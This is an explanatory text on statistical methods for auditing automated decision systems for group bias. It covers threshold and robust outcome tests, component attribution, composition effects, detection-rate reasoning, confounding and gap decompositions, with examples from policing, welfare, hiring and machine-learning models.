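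A valid outcome test has to compare marginal cases, as Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy discuss in *On Outcome Tests of Bias*. One way to find them is to compare strict and lenient officials at an agency that assigns cases more or less at random. The comparison shows the outcomes of cases that only the lenient officials would approve. This method requires records of each official's decisions, and it doesn't work for a single automated system.

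### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues tried to infer the thresholds themselves. Their threshold test models a police search as follows.

1. An officer stops a driver and judges the probability that the driver is carrying contraband, using everything the officer can see. These probabilities vary among drivers, and the model gives them a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.
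2. The officer searches the driver if the probability exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department.
3. The search finds contraband with the probability that the officer judged.

The search rate is then the area under the curve above the threshold, and precision is the average probability above it. A computer searches for curves and thresholds that reproduce the observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

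| Drivers | Search rate | Precision | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

If these estimates are right, the size of a precision gap is a poor guide to the difference in standards. Precision was only 3 points lower for Black drivers than for white drivers, but the estimated threshold was 8 points lower. For Asian drivers, precision was 6 points lower than for white drivers, while the estimated threshold was about the same. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%). Simoiu and colleagues suggest that Black drivers there more often had contraband in plain view, which would have raised precision.

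The estimates depend heavily on the model. Each group in each department has three unknowns, two for the shape of the curve and one for the threshold, but only two observed rates. In North Carolina that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues assumed that each curve combines an effect of race that is the same in every department with an effect of department that is the same for every race. This reduces the unknowns to 606, but the search data can't establish that the assumption is true. The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost perfectly and precision to within about 3 points. That is some reassurance, but a different set of curves and thresholds might fit equally well. The family of curves is also a choice. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta distribution with another family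 to make the calculation about a hundred times faster. Goel, who helped devise the test, and Gaebler now describe it as sensitive to the exact form of the model.

An audit of one system and two groups has six unknowns but only four observed rates. Adding offices doesn't help, because with two groups the unknowns always outnumber the observations by two. The auditors in the running example would therefore get an answer that depended mainly on their assumptions.

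### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's alternative needs only the two rates for each group. They combine the benchmark test with the outcome test, and conclude that a lender holds a group to a higher bar only if two conditions are both met:

1. the lender approves a smaller share of that group's applicants, and
2. the group's borrowers repay more often.

In the example with one 50% threshold, the group with the higher repayment rate also received more loans. The first condition therefore fails, and the test is correctly inconclusive.

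The test assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property. Among applicants with the same true probability of repaying, the share who belong to group B must either only rise or only fall as that probability increases. This tends to hold if good and bad risks are about equally hard to tell apart in the two groups. It fails if one group is bunched in the middle and the other has more people at both extremes.

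To prove this, suppose both conditions are met for group B, but the lender holds B to the same standard as group A or a lower one.

- If B has the higher base rate of repayment, the assumption implies that at least as large a share of B as of A would clear any given bar. Lowering the bar for B can only let more people through. So the lender cannot be approving B less often, and the first condition fails.
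- If B has the lower base rate, the assumption implies that among people who clear any given bar, those in B repay no more often than those in A. Lowering the bar for B adds weaker applicants and reduces its repayment rate further. So B's borrowers cannot be repaying more often, and the second condition fails.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so B must face a higher standard. The analyst doesn't need to know which group has the higher base rate. This is the method's main advantage, because an agency seldom knows the outcomes for people it did not select.

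The test can fail when the assumption doesn't hold. In the paper's *Supporting Information*, Gaebler and Goel describe a lender with a single 50% threshold who approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Borrowers in the first group repay 62% of the time, and those in the second repay 67% of the time. Both conditions are met for the second group, yet there is no double standard. The second group's probabilities are more spread out, so the lender can more easily identify and reject that group's bad risks.

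Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed a worse case, in which officers search one group more often and find contraband on it less often (39% against 44%). These rates could arise from a threshold of 30% for that group and 35% for the other, but they could equally arise if the other group's threshold were 25%, and therefore the lower of the two. Simoiu and colleagues regard such a situation as quite ordinary. For example, innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously around the police, which makes them harder to distinguish from guilty people. If so, the robust test would too readily indicate a double standard against the groups auditors tend to worry about.

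Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions from data on loans, reoffending, police searches and law school applicants. The assumption held approximately in all four when they compared Black or Hispanic people with white people. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds. The robust test was nearly always right when it gave an answer, and it almost always gave none when the thresholds were equal. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated decisions favoured. The robust test was less useful when base rates were far apart, as among the law school applicants, because it could then detect only a large double standard. These simulations are good evidence that small violations of the assumption do little harm, but weaker evidence about settings where one group is much easier to assess, because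 the estimated distributions did not include such a difference.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination in search decisions against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel count this against the ordinary test because it conflicts with most earlier research. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm the robust test, and missing data prevented them from checking the assumption directly on the Californian stops.

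### Reading the test when a flag is a burden

In investigations and searches, a low bar is the harmful one, so the test's conditions are reversed. If a system flags one group more often, and those flags are correct less often, it is applying a lower bar of suspicion to that group. This form of the test works for both British welfare checks and police searches.

| | Flags on group B correct less often | Flags on group B correct more often |
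|---|---|---|
| Group B flagged more often | Lower bar for group B | Inconclusive |
| Group B flagged less often | Inconclusive | Lower bar for group A |

An inconclusive result does not rule out unfairness. In the example with base rates of 30% and 20%, the second group had both a lower flag rate (24% against 31%) and lower precision (67% against 77%), so the test is inconclusive. But if the same evidence is equally informative in both groups, the system applied a considerable double standard, flagging people in the second group once their risk reached 37% and people in the first only at 50%.

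The test can also miss a different kind of unfairness. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. It covers only papers scored near the acceptance threshold, which reduces the problem of inframarginality. At equal reviewer scores, papers with no author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. If the conference held these papers to a higher bar, they should later have done better than the others, for instance in citations. Ibrahim and colleagues found no evidence of this across 27 comparisons, but they write that the null result "is not an exoneration". The gap was 3.4 points when authors had already posted the paper publicly under their names, and 0.2 points otherwise. The people making the final decisions may have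 been using the authors' institutions as a clue to quality, which blind review is meant to prevent. If the clue is accurate, papers at the margin turn out equally well and an outcome test detects nothing.

### The test applied to the example

In the running example, the system flagged 10% of each group. Group B's flags were correct less often, but the system did not flag group B more often, so the robust test is inconclusive.

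Now suppose group B had 800 people instead of 1,000, with the same 100 flags and 60 confirmations. Its flag rate is 12.5% against 10% for group A, and its precision is still 60% against 70%. Both conditions are met, which points to a lower bar for group B. Sampling error affects both comparisons, and Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each in one direction and taking the larger p-value. Here the values are about 0.02 for the flag rates and 0.03 for precision, so the combined result has a p-value of about 0.03. (The value for precision is half the 0.06 calculated earlier because it counts gaps in only one direction.)

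Only the number of unflagged people in group B changed, so the result depends on whom the auditors count as eligible. Gaebler and Goel analysed searches rather than stops partly because the people officers could have searched are those they stopped, while it's unclear whom they could have stopped. An auditor of a welfare system would similarly have to decide whether to count everyone receiving a benefit or only those whose claims the model scored.

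A single threshold could also explain this variant. The earlier mixture of strong and weak cases gives the same 60% whether group B has 800 people or 1,000. With 800, group B makes up 16% of the people below the threshold, 33% of the weak cases and 8% of the strong ones. Its share rises and then falls, which violates the test's assumption. An auditor needs the scores to distinguish this from a real double standard, because flag rates and precision alone are not enough.

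### Checking the score near the cut-off

Whether a model applies a double standard depends on the true risk at its cut-off, which can differ between groups even when the cut-off is the same for everyone. If the score overstates one group's risk, the same score gives weaker grounds for action in that group. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even when nobody intended it.

COMPAS has this fault because it ignores gender. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that among defendants who scored seven in Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone scoring seven or more would therefore detain women at a lower level of risk than men.

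To check for this, an auditor takes the people who scored just above the cut-off and compares how many flags were correct in each group. Two very different systems could lie behind the figures for group B:

| Flags on group B | One standard | Double standard |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 16 of 20 correct (80%) | 48 of 60 correct (80%) |
| Just above the cut-off | 44 of 80 correct (55%) | 12 of 40 correct (30%) |
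| All flags | 60 of 100 correct | 60 of 100 correct |

In group A, 88 of the 160 flags just above the cut-off (55%) were correct. In the first case, group B's rate matches, and the precision gap arises only because group B has fewer strong cases. In the second, group B's rate is 25 percentage points lower, because people in group B with the same scores are much less likely to have a true label. The 95% interval for that difference is about 9 to 41 points, so even this small audit could detect it. The audit would probably miss scores that overstated group B's chance of a true label by 10 points. The auditor also has to choose how wide a band of scores to use. A wide band brings back inframarginality, because the groups may be distributed differently within it, and a narrow one contains few cases.

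If the scores and outcomes are available, this check is better evidence than the robust outcome test, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the risk distributions. Gaebler and Goel expect their test to be most useful when an analyst can't estimate risk accurately. Like every method here, the check can mislead if the labels are wrong. It also usually covers only the flagged side of the cut-off, because few unflagged people have labels.

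A score can also pass the check and still be unfair. *Fairness in machine learning* argues that miscalibration reliably leads to unjustified differences in treatment, but that people may still object to a calibrated tool if it exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. Suppose the 80 weak cases in the left-hand column are 40 people with an 80% risk and 40 with a 30% risk, and the model gives them all 55% because it lacks an input that would separate them. The score is calibrated, so it passes the check, but with the extra input the system would not have flagged 40 of the 100 people it flagged in group B. Gaebler and Goel give the historical example of redlining, in which American lenders ignored good evidence about individual borrowers and so could justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

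## How much does it prove that no component was found to be biased?

The auditors in the running example looked for a biased component and found none. That is evidence that there isn't one, but its strength depends on how likely their search was to find one if it existed. The usual methods find some faults easily and nearly always miss others.

### Tracing a gap to a component

The simplest method is to remove an input and measure how the gap changes. The auditor can delete the input or shuffle its values among people so that it no longer carries information. If the gap shrinks, the input was contributing to it. The auditor needs the system, a set of cases with known labels, and each person's group. As in any rerun, some newly flagged cases may have no labels.

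Removing a component can also close the gap by stopping the system from working. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tested a rebuilt version of a published system that decides whether TikTok clips are suitable for children. The system wrongly flagged 16.7% of safe clips whose language the software could not identify, against 8.7% of safe English clips. When they removed the video, the gap fell to zero, but only because the system then flagged every clip. Removing the speech or the on-screen text left the gap unchanged, so the tests did not show where the gap came from.

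A second method, which Young and Matthews used, is to change only an input linked to group membership and see which decisions change. The auditor needs only cases and the ability to query the system. This test misses any proxy that the auditor leaves unchanged. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a model on US census data to predict high incomes, as a stand-in for hiring software. The model selected women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Barach reset sex, race and age to the same values for everyone and corrected every decision that changed. Women's selection rate rose to only 44.9% of men's, because education and working hours, which Barach had classed as legitimate inputs, also differ by sex.

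This test also does not show whether the system is right to use an input. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked language models which of two simulated patients should have priority, and changed fields that tracked a hidden group. With one model, the change shifted the probability of choosing a patient by 24 percentage points when the fields predicted nothing about medical need, and by 21 points when the fields were informative enough to justify a shift of 23 points. An auditor who saw only the shifts would have treated the two cases alike.

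A third method uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the gap among the inputs. The auditor measures the gap with every combination of inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the gap when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The values add up to the part of the gap that the inputs produce. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) defines the calculation for precision and other measures, but its worked example uses the share of high earners that a model identifies. That share was about 24 points higher for men than for women. After conversion to percentage points, age contributed 21.5, working hours 14.0 and education 3.4, while marital status reduced the gap by 14.8.

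Contributions can have opposite signs, so a system with no overall gap can still contain large effects that cancel out. How the gap is divided among the inputs also depends partly on the choice of rule. A related rule, which gives each input the effect it has alone plus an equal share of whatever is left over, attributes about 41 points to age instead of 21.5.

The fourth method, causal mediation, requires access to a model's internal values. The auditor runs two prompts that differ only in a detail such as "she" or "he", then copies the values of one internal component from the second run into the first. The change in the answer measures how much of that detail's effect passes through the component. Studies usually test components one at a time, which can be misleading. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares individual and joint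 effects for attention heads, the units that move information between words. In one small model, altering the 40% of heads with the largest individual effects raised the relative probability of a continuation that went against gender stereotypes by 42%. Altering a set of the same size, chosen for its joint effect, raised it by 275%.

### Why a real fault can escape

Many inputs can each carry a little information about group. Suppose a score adds up 50 independent inputs with equal weight, and each is 0.1 standard deviations higher on average in group B. If the groups were the same size, guessing someone's group from one input would be right about 52% of the time, so each input looks harmless. But the total score differs between the groups by 0.7 standard deviations, and removing any one input would shrink the difference in average scores by only 2%. Confirming that nationality is not an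 input is therefore a weak check for an oversight body to rely on.

An auditor can look for group information that is spread thinly across a system's internal representation by training a separate model to predict group from the whole representation. When Subasi and Chudziak did this with the TikTok system's representation of text, they could predict a clip's language category far better than chance (a score of 0.71, against 0.30). They could not do so from the video. The text result shows that the information is available, but not that the system uses it.

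Something similar may explain a failed search by Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. The image model they studied recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones (from just 29 images). Removing the three attention heads they suspected did not improve recognition of older guards at all. They suggest that information about age is spread across the model, though they accept that their method may have picked the wrong heads. Their search for gender bias succeeded, but removing the four heads it identified reduced the association between gender and the model's predictions by only about 5%, from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing random heads made no difference.

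Inputs can also affect precision without changing a group's average score. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, split the difference between groups' scores into four parts:

- the direct effect of using group as an input
- the indirect effect of other inputs whose averages differ by group
- the interaction between those two effects
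- a structural part, which arises when scores are more spread out in one group.

The structural part can exist even if the groups' average scores are equal. It matters for precision because a group with more varied scores tends to have more people far above the threshold.

Redundancy and interaction cause a different problem. Suppose the groups have equal base rates, so that a system with no inputs would flag at random and have no precision gap. Two inputs could then produce the same 10-point gap in two ways:

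| Inputs in use | Gap if the inputs duplicate each other | Gap if they matter only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit history only | 10 | 0 |
| Address only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the first case, removing either input changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. In the second, removing an input reveals the problem, but testing each input on its own doesn't. Shapley values give each input 5 points in both cases, so an auditor can use them to detect the problem but not to identify which kind it is. The TikTok audit may have run into the first problem, because it removed speech and on-screen text separately, and each could have made up for the loss of the other.

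Language models can compensate in this way without being designed to. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect grew to compensate. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the compensation is usually incomplete, so removal still tends to identify the most important components but may miss borderline ones.

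Auditors also can't test an input that the system lacks, so every component may pass even when a missing input leads the system to flag weak cases in group B, as in the earlier example. Other components exist, but auditors can't examine them. In *Applied and Filtered*, the auditors could not see how the commercial platform matched and ranked job candidates, and the agency had no record of the candidates it filtered out.

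### Fair components can form an unfair system

Even a perfect test of every component would not show that the whole system is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that components that are each fair can be unfair when combined. The paper counts a component as fair if people who are similar for its purpose have similar chances of a positive decision.

Suppose a job advert and a grocery advert compete for one space on a web page, and the grocery advert wins whenever both advertisers bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each with the same probability, p′. The grocery advertiser bids for them with different probabilities, p₁ and p₂, because one of them buys more groceries. Their chances of seeing the job advert are

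(1 − p₁) × p′ and (1 − p₂) × p′

If p′ is 80%, p₁ is 50% and p₂ is 10%, two equally qualified people have 40% and 72% chances of hearing about the job, even though both advertisers behaved fairly by the standard of their own task. Dwork and Ilvento show that, for essentially any two tasks and any rule for choosing between them, some pair of fair components will combine unfairly, but they don't show how often this happens.

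Precision gaps can arise in the same way. Suppose the system in the running example consists of two rules, and flags anyone who meets either of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who meet rule 1 | 240 (156 correct) | 60 (39 correct) |
| People who meet rule 2 | 240 (156 correct) | 60 (39 correct) |
| People who meet both | 80 (32 correct) | 20 (18 correct) |
| People who meet either | 400 (280 correct) | 100 (60 correct) |

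Each rule flags 6% of each group, and 65% of its flags are correct in both. An auditor who tested the rules separately would find no difference between the groups. The combined system still has a precision of 70% for group A and 60% for group B, because the rules tend to make the same mistakes in group A and catch the same true cases in group B. If the agency flagged only people who met both rules, the gap would reverse, with a precision of 40% for group A and 90% for group B.

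Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair on their own can form a fair system, so component tests can mislead in either direction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* extends the point to combinations of algorithms, people and procedures, and concludes that auditors must analyse the whole system.

The steps that join components are easy to overlook. The TikTok system split words into fragments and kept only the first 64 from each clip's text. The limit was the same for every language, but Vietnamese text needs more fragments per character. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip. Subasi and Chudziak found this difference only because they examined what reached the model as well as the model itself. They did not test whether it changed any decisions.

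### How far a failed search lowers the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a biased component exists after a search has found nothing:

q(1 − d) / [ q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f) ]

Here q is the probability before the search, d is the detection rate (how often the search finds a biased component when there is one), and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose q is 50%, d is 60% and f is 10%. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the bottom is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the probability falls from 50% to about 31%. If the search had flagged a component as biased, the probability would have risen to 86%.

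The table shows the probability that remains after finding nothing, with a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 16% | 44% | 76% |
| 60% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 80% | 5% | 18% | 47% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Finding no biased component is not evidence that none exists if the audit's detection rate is no higher than its false alarm rate. The starting probability that some component is biased should already account for the precision gap, because a biased component makes a gap more likely.

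Some real audits use tests with low detection rates. The gap in the TikTok system's decisions was not statistically significant, but the test compared only 12 safe clips from one group with 46 from the other. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that it had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed. If such a gap was 50% likely beforehand and the test's false alarm rate was 5%, the null result lowers that probability only to 48%.

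A second search helps only if it can find faults that the first missed. Two independent searches with the rates in the main example would lower the probability from 50% to about 16%. But if both searches remove one input at a time, they will tend to miss the same redundant or thinly spread faults, and the probability may stay close to 31%.

When an audit finds no biased component, that explanation becomes less likely and all the others become more likely. Some of these, such as differences in risk between the groups, don't involve unfairness, but others do, such as biased labels or individually fair rules that are unfair in combination. The 31% is therefore not the probability that the system is unfair.

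### Planting a known bias

Auditors seldom know their detection rate, but they can measure it by planting a bias and checking whether the search finds it. Wu and Xiao ran a simpler check. Using real hospital records, they asked a language model which of two discharged patients to call first. Replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values drawn from another racial group changed the choice by only 0.2 points. They then switched a patient from private insurance to Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, and made Medicaid status predictive enough to justify a shift of 10.4 points, but the choice shifted by 40.3. The test could therefore detect an effect of insurer, although Wu and Xiao caution that the second change was different in kind and does not explain the first result.

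A fuller check would estimate both rates in the formula:

1. Make 40 copies of the audit data and shuffle the group labels in each, so that any fault already in the system no longer lines up with group.
2. In 20 of the copies, plant a fault large enough to create a 10-point precision gap.
3. Have the auditors search all 40 without knowing which copies contain a fault.
4. Count how many planted faults they find and how many of the other 20 copies they wrongly report as biased.

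If auditors find 12 of 20 known faults in a trial audit, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. Assuming a 10% false alarm rate and a 50% probability of a biased component before the real audit, finding none would leave a probability between 20% and 41% that one exists.

The planted faults should include difficult ones, such as proxies spread over many inputs, duplicated inputs and rules that interact. A check that uses only a single biased input will make the search look better than it is. Suppose half of the plausible faults are simple and the search finds 90% of them, while the other half are difficult and it finds 30%. The overall detection rate is 60%, and finding nothing still leaves a 31% chance of a biased component. Difficult faults account for 27 of those 31 percentage points, so repeating the same search would achieve little.

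## Could a hidden confounder explain the gap?

A precision gap can also come from differences between the cases themselves. Suppose the auditors in the running example pull the files behind all 500 flags and sort them into simple cases, with one income document, and complex cases, with several that investigators must reconcile.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 240 of 320 correct (75%) | 30 of 40 correct (75%) |
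| Complex cases | 40 of 80 correct (50%) | 30 of 60 correct (50%) |
| All flags | 280 of 400 correct (70%) | 60 of 100 correct (60%) |

When the auditors sorted the files by case type, a method called stratification, they found that the groups had equal precision within each type. Case type had been a hidden confounder. Complex cases make up 60% of group B's flags but only 20% of group A's, and flags on complex cases are correct 25 percentage points less often. The 40-point difference in mix therefore lowers group B's overall precision by 0.40 × 25 = 10 points, which is the whole gap.

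The gap of zero within each type is an estimate. Combining the two comparisons gives a 95% interval of about −11 to 11 points for the adjusted gap, so the auditors can't rule out that the full 10-point gap remains after adjustment.

Errors in the records can also make a confounder seem to explain less of the gap than it does. Suppose caseworkers had written down the wrong case type in one file in five, at random. Precision would then differ between the groups by about 5 points among cases recorded as simple and about 9 points among those recorded as complex. The auditors would attribute only about a quarter of the gap to case type, although it accounts for all of it.

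### Why does one group have more complex cases?

Two different causes would produce the same table. People in group B may more often hold several part-time jobs, and so have more payslips. Alternatively, staff at the agency may distrust group B and ask its members for extra documents, which produce discrepancies that turn out to be innocent.

If staff are the cause, adjusting for case type hides the unfairness. If they had asked both groups for the same documents, only 20 of group B's 100 flags might have been complex, and its precision would have been 70%. The extra requests would then account for the entire gap, yet the comparison within case types shows no gap. This is over-adjustment, which means controlling for something that the suspected treatment helped to produce. Both causes can also contribute. If 40 of the 100 flags would have been complex without the extra requests, then 5 points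 of the gap come from the requests and 5 from the difference in jobs.

No calculation on these counts can separate the two accounts. The auditors have to find out who determined the case type and when. A job that someone held before applying is safer to adjust for than a document count that grew after staff opened the file. (Even a difference that the agency had no part in may not justify the gap, which is a separate question.)

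### Gaps that disappear when cases are pooled

Stratifying can also reveal a gap. Suppose each group has 50 flags on housing benefit and 50 on disability benefit. Precision on housing benefit is 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and precision on disability benefit is 60% for group A and 80% for group B. Overall precision is 70% for both groups, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would miss the 20-point gap within each benefit.

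Hiring software provides a real example, though it concerns selection rates, not precision. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all of which went through one vendor, pymetrics. Its models score people on how they play online games. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. US regulators look for groups whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and no group's overall rate was that low.

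Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they examined each position separately. In 10.6% of positions with enough data, Black applicants fell below the four-fifths line by a statistically significant margin, even after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Those positions received about 26% of applications from Black applicants. Grouping positions by broad occupation revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering.

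In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the researchers, says the pattern was roughly like a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. This probably explains only part of the masking. White applicants fell below the line in just 0.5% of positions, which suggests that much of the masking came from averaging large gaps with small ones. Each position's benchmark was also the group that did best there, so chance probably exaggerated some of the gaps.

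### Which factors can an auditor control for?

A table is enough for one factor and two case types. For a model with dozens of inputs, Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled evaluation, which reweights the whole population to resemble one group. It works as follows for the flags in the running example.

1. Choose a control variable, here case type.
2. Weight every flag by the probability that a flag of its type belongs to group B. That is 40/360 for simple cases and 60/140 for complex ones.
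3. Calculate the weighted precision of all 500 flags. The correct flags have a total weight of 60 and all flags a total weight of 100, so the answer is 60%. Without weights it was 68%.
4. Subtract this from group B's actual precision, also 60%. The difference is zero, so case type accounts for the gap.

These weights always lie between 0 and 1. Other schemes divide by such probabilities, so a few unusual cases can dominate the result.

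Whether a control variable can account for a gap depends on how the data arose. Pfohl and colleagues describe this with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The inputs may cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to heart disease, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as when a disease produces symptoms. Groups can differ at either stage or at both, which gives the six structures mentioned earlier. The table shows which controls should remove a gap. An "optimal" model predicts as well as the available information allows in every group.

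| What differs between the groups | Model ignores group | Model uses group |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, though the same inputs carry the same risk (covariate shift) | Inputs, or the score if the model is optimal | Inputs or the score, if the model is optimal |
| The base rate, though a given outcome produces the same inputs (label shift) | Outcome | The score, if the model is optimal |
| The risk attached to the same inputs, or the inputs that a given outcome produces (the other four structures) | None of these | The score, if the model is optimal |

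Whether an auditor finds unfairness can depend on which variable they control for. In the earlier example, equal error rates and different base rates gave precisions of 77% and 67%. Controlling for the outcome removes that gap. Controlling for the score instead would expose the double standard, because people with equal scores would have unequal risks.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where precision behaved as the table predicts, and then on Californian census records. One model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and another whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. They compared racial and ethnic groups mainly on log loss, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from outcomes. For income, the inputs accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups. For insurance, they generally did not, and adding a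 person's group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics but different ethnicities had different chances of being insured, presumably because of factors missing from the records. Nobody knows the true causal graph for the census data, so the result can test an assumption about the graph but can't confirm a complete one.

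Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a real difference between populations from a poorly fitted model. Suppose the developers in the running example had trained their model on very few complex cases, and a better model could raise precision on those cases from 50% to 70%. The gap between groups would shrink from 10 points to 2, but controlling for case type would give a gap of zero for both models. An auditor who gets this result should check whether more data or a different model would improve decisions on complex cases before attributing the gap to a real difference between the groups.

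An auditor can also control for so much that the groups can no longer be compared. If the inputs together almost identify a person's group, the reweighted population consists almost entirely of group B's members. The auditor is then comparing group B with itself, and the gap vanishes whatever caused it. Before trusting a gap of zero, the auditor should count how many cases from group A resemble those in group B.

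The method also doesn't answer the question about the extra documents. In Pfohl and colleagues' graphs, an unobserved factor links group to the other variables, but the graphs don't specify whether that factor is a difference in jobs or staff distrust.

### Splitting the gap by type of shift

When a model performs worse in a new population, an analyst can split the drop into covariate shift, the part due to a different mix of inputs, and outcome shift, the part due to a different relationship between inputs and outcomes. An auditor can apply this to a precision gap by treating group A's flags as the old population and group B's as the new one. In the running example, switching to group B's mix of cases while keeping group A's precision for each type of case lowers precision from 70% to 60%, so covariate shift accounts for all 10 points of the gap.

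The split can help auditors choose a remedy. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, note that developers usually respond to covariate shift by retraining on reweighted data, and to outcome shift by collecting new data from the affected population. Their method also uses Shapley values to credit individual variables. A variable gets more credit if a change confined to that variable would reproduce the pattern of performance drops across different kinds of people.

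They tested the method on a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because of covariate shift. Nearly every variable differed between the two populations, so comparing averages gave little guidance. The method singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental health and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

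In a second case, a model that predicted public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but only 66% accurate in Louisiana. The main cause was outcome shift, and income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

An average drop can hide a much larger one in part of the population. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SHIFT, a two-stage set of tests. The analyst first decides how large a subgroup and how large a drop would matter. The first stage then uses half the data to search for a subgroup harmed by either kind of shift, and the other half to test whether the harm is real. If it is, the second stage tests whether a change in a few variables could account for it.

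When Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one serving mostly poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of patients. The tests for both kinds of shift pointed to the number of emergency visits, which they then found the two hospitals had extracted differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup. A purely statistical result led them to a specific fault they could verify, which is about the best such methods can do.

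SHIFT's second stage lists a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to reject it. With few cases, almost any variable will pass, for the same reason that a small audit finds no significant gap. Singh and colleagues leave it to experts to confirm which explanation is right. The answer also depends on which variables the analyst allows as candidates. Singh and colleagues found that demographic variables could explain the drop in insurance predictions between two states. Feng and colleagues had studied the same states and attributed the drop to income, but their method treated demographics as background and did not score them. Both papers also used thousands of cases and measured accuracy rather than precision, so a precision audit with 100 flags in one group could support only the simple two-way split.

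### Is the unexplained part discrimination?

Economists have split gaps like this since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for differences in average wages. In the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, the analyst fits a regression for each group, an equation that predicts wages from characteristics such as education and experience. One part of the gap reflects differences in those characteristics. The other reflects differences in what each group earns for the same characteristics. For precision and case types, the calculation is

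gap = Σ pA(wA − wB) + Σ wB(pA − pB)

where w is the share of a group's flags that are of a given type, p is the group's precision for that type, and Σ adds up the types. By convention, the first sum is the "explained" part and the second the "unexplained" part.

In the running example, the unexplained part of the gap is zero. Suppose instead only 24 of group B's 60 complex flags were correct, so its precision is 40% on complex cases and 54% overall. The gap is then 16 points, and there are two equally legitimate ways to divide it.

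| Reference | Explained by case mix | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's precision for each type | 10 points | 6 points |
| Group B's precision for each type | 14 points | 2 points |

The two divisions of the gap answer different questions. With group A's precision as the reference, the explained part is the gap that would remain if group B's flags were as reliable as group A's on each type of case. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, emphasise how much the division depends on the choice of reference. An auditor should report both divisions, or explain why one suits the question better.

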